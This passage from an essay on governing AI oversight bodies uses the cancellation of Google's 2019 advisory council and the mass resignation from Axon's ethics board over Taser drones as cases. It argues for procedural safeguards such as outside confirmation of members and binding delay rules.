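Private bodies have more freedom to protect their members, because the dispute in *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's constitutional power over federal officials. A company, a trust or a standards body can write fixed terms and removal only for cause into its rules. It can also let each group that nominates members fill its own vacancies. If a university had chosen the three members concerned about AI risk, for example, it could choose their replacements after a purge, and its choices would matter as much as anything in the voting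 rules.

### Two advisory boards

Advisory boards have the weakest protection, since a company can ignore or close them. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. Google had deliberately chosen people with different backgrounds and opinions, including Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

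More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

An oversight body that seats opposed camps could easily face a similar campaign against one of its members, even though this dispute was not about how dangerous AI is. Google had chosen all the members itself and had no agreed procedure for hearing objections to them. It could keep James and face continued protests, dismiss her and anger conservatives, or abandon the project. If an outside panel had confirmed the members after a period for objections, Google could at least have pointed to a decision that was not its own. This might not have satisfied the employees, many of whom thought her views should have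 ruled her out from the start.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board advised against using facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. That two-thirds majority would meet most of the supermajority requirements discussed earlier.

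Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. This plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Axon had told board members only shortly before the announcement, and went ahead although they urged it not to.

Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. Only eight members had voted against the earlier trial, so at least one of those who resigned had not. Members who disagreed about armed drones could still agree that the company should not bypass its board.

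The resignations had more effect than the vote, partly because they attracted so much publicity, but they also left the company without most of its critics. Even a modest binding rule might have prevented this. Axon could have agreed by contract to wait 30 days and publish its reasons before acting against the board's advice. The company would have kept the final decision, but the board would have had a month to argue with Smith before he announced the plan.
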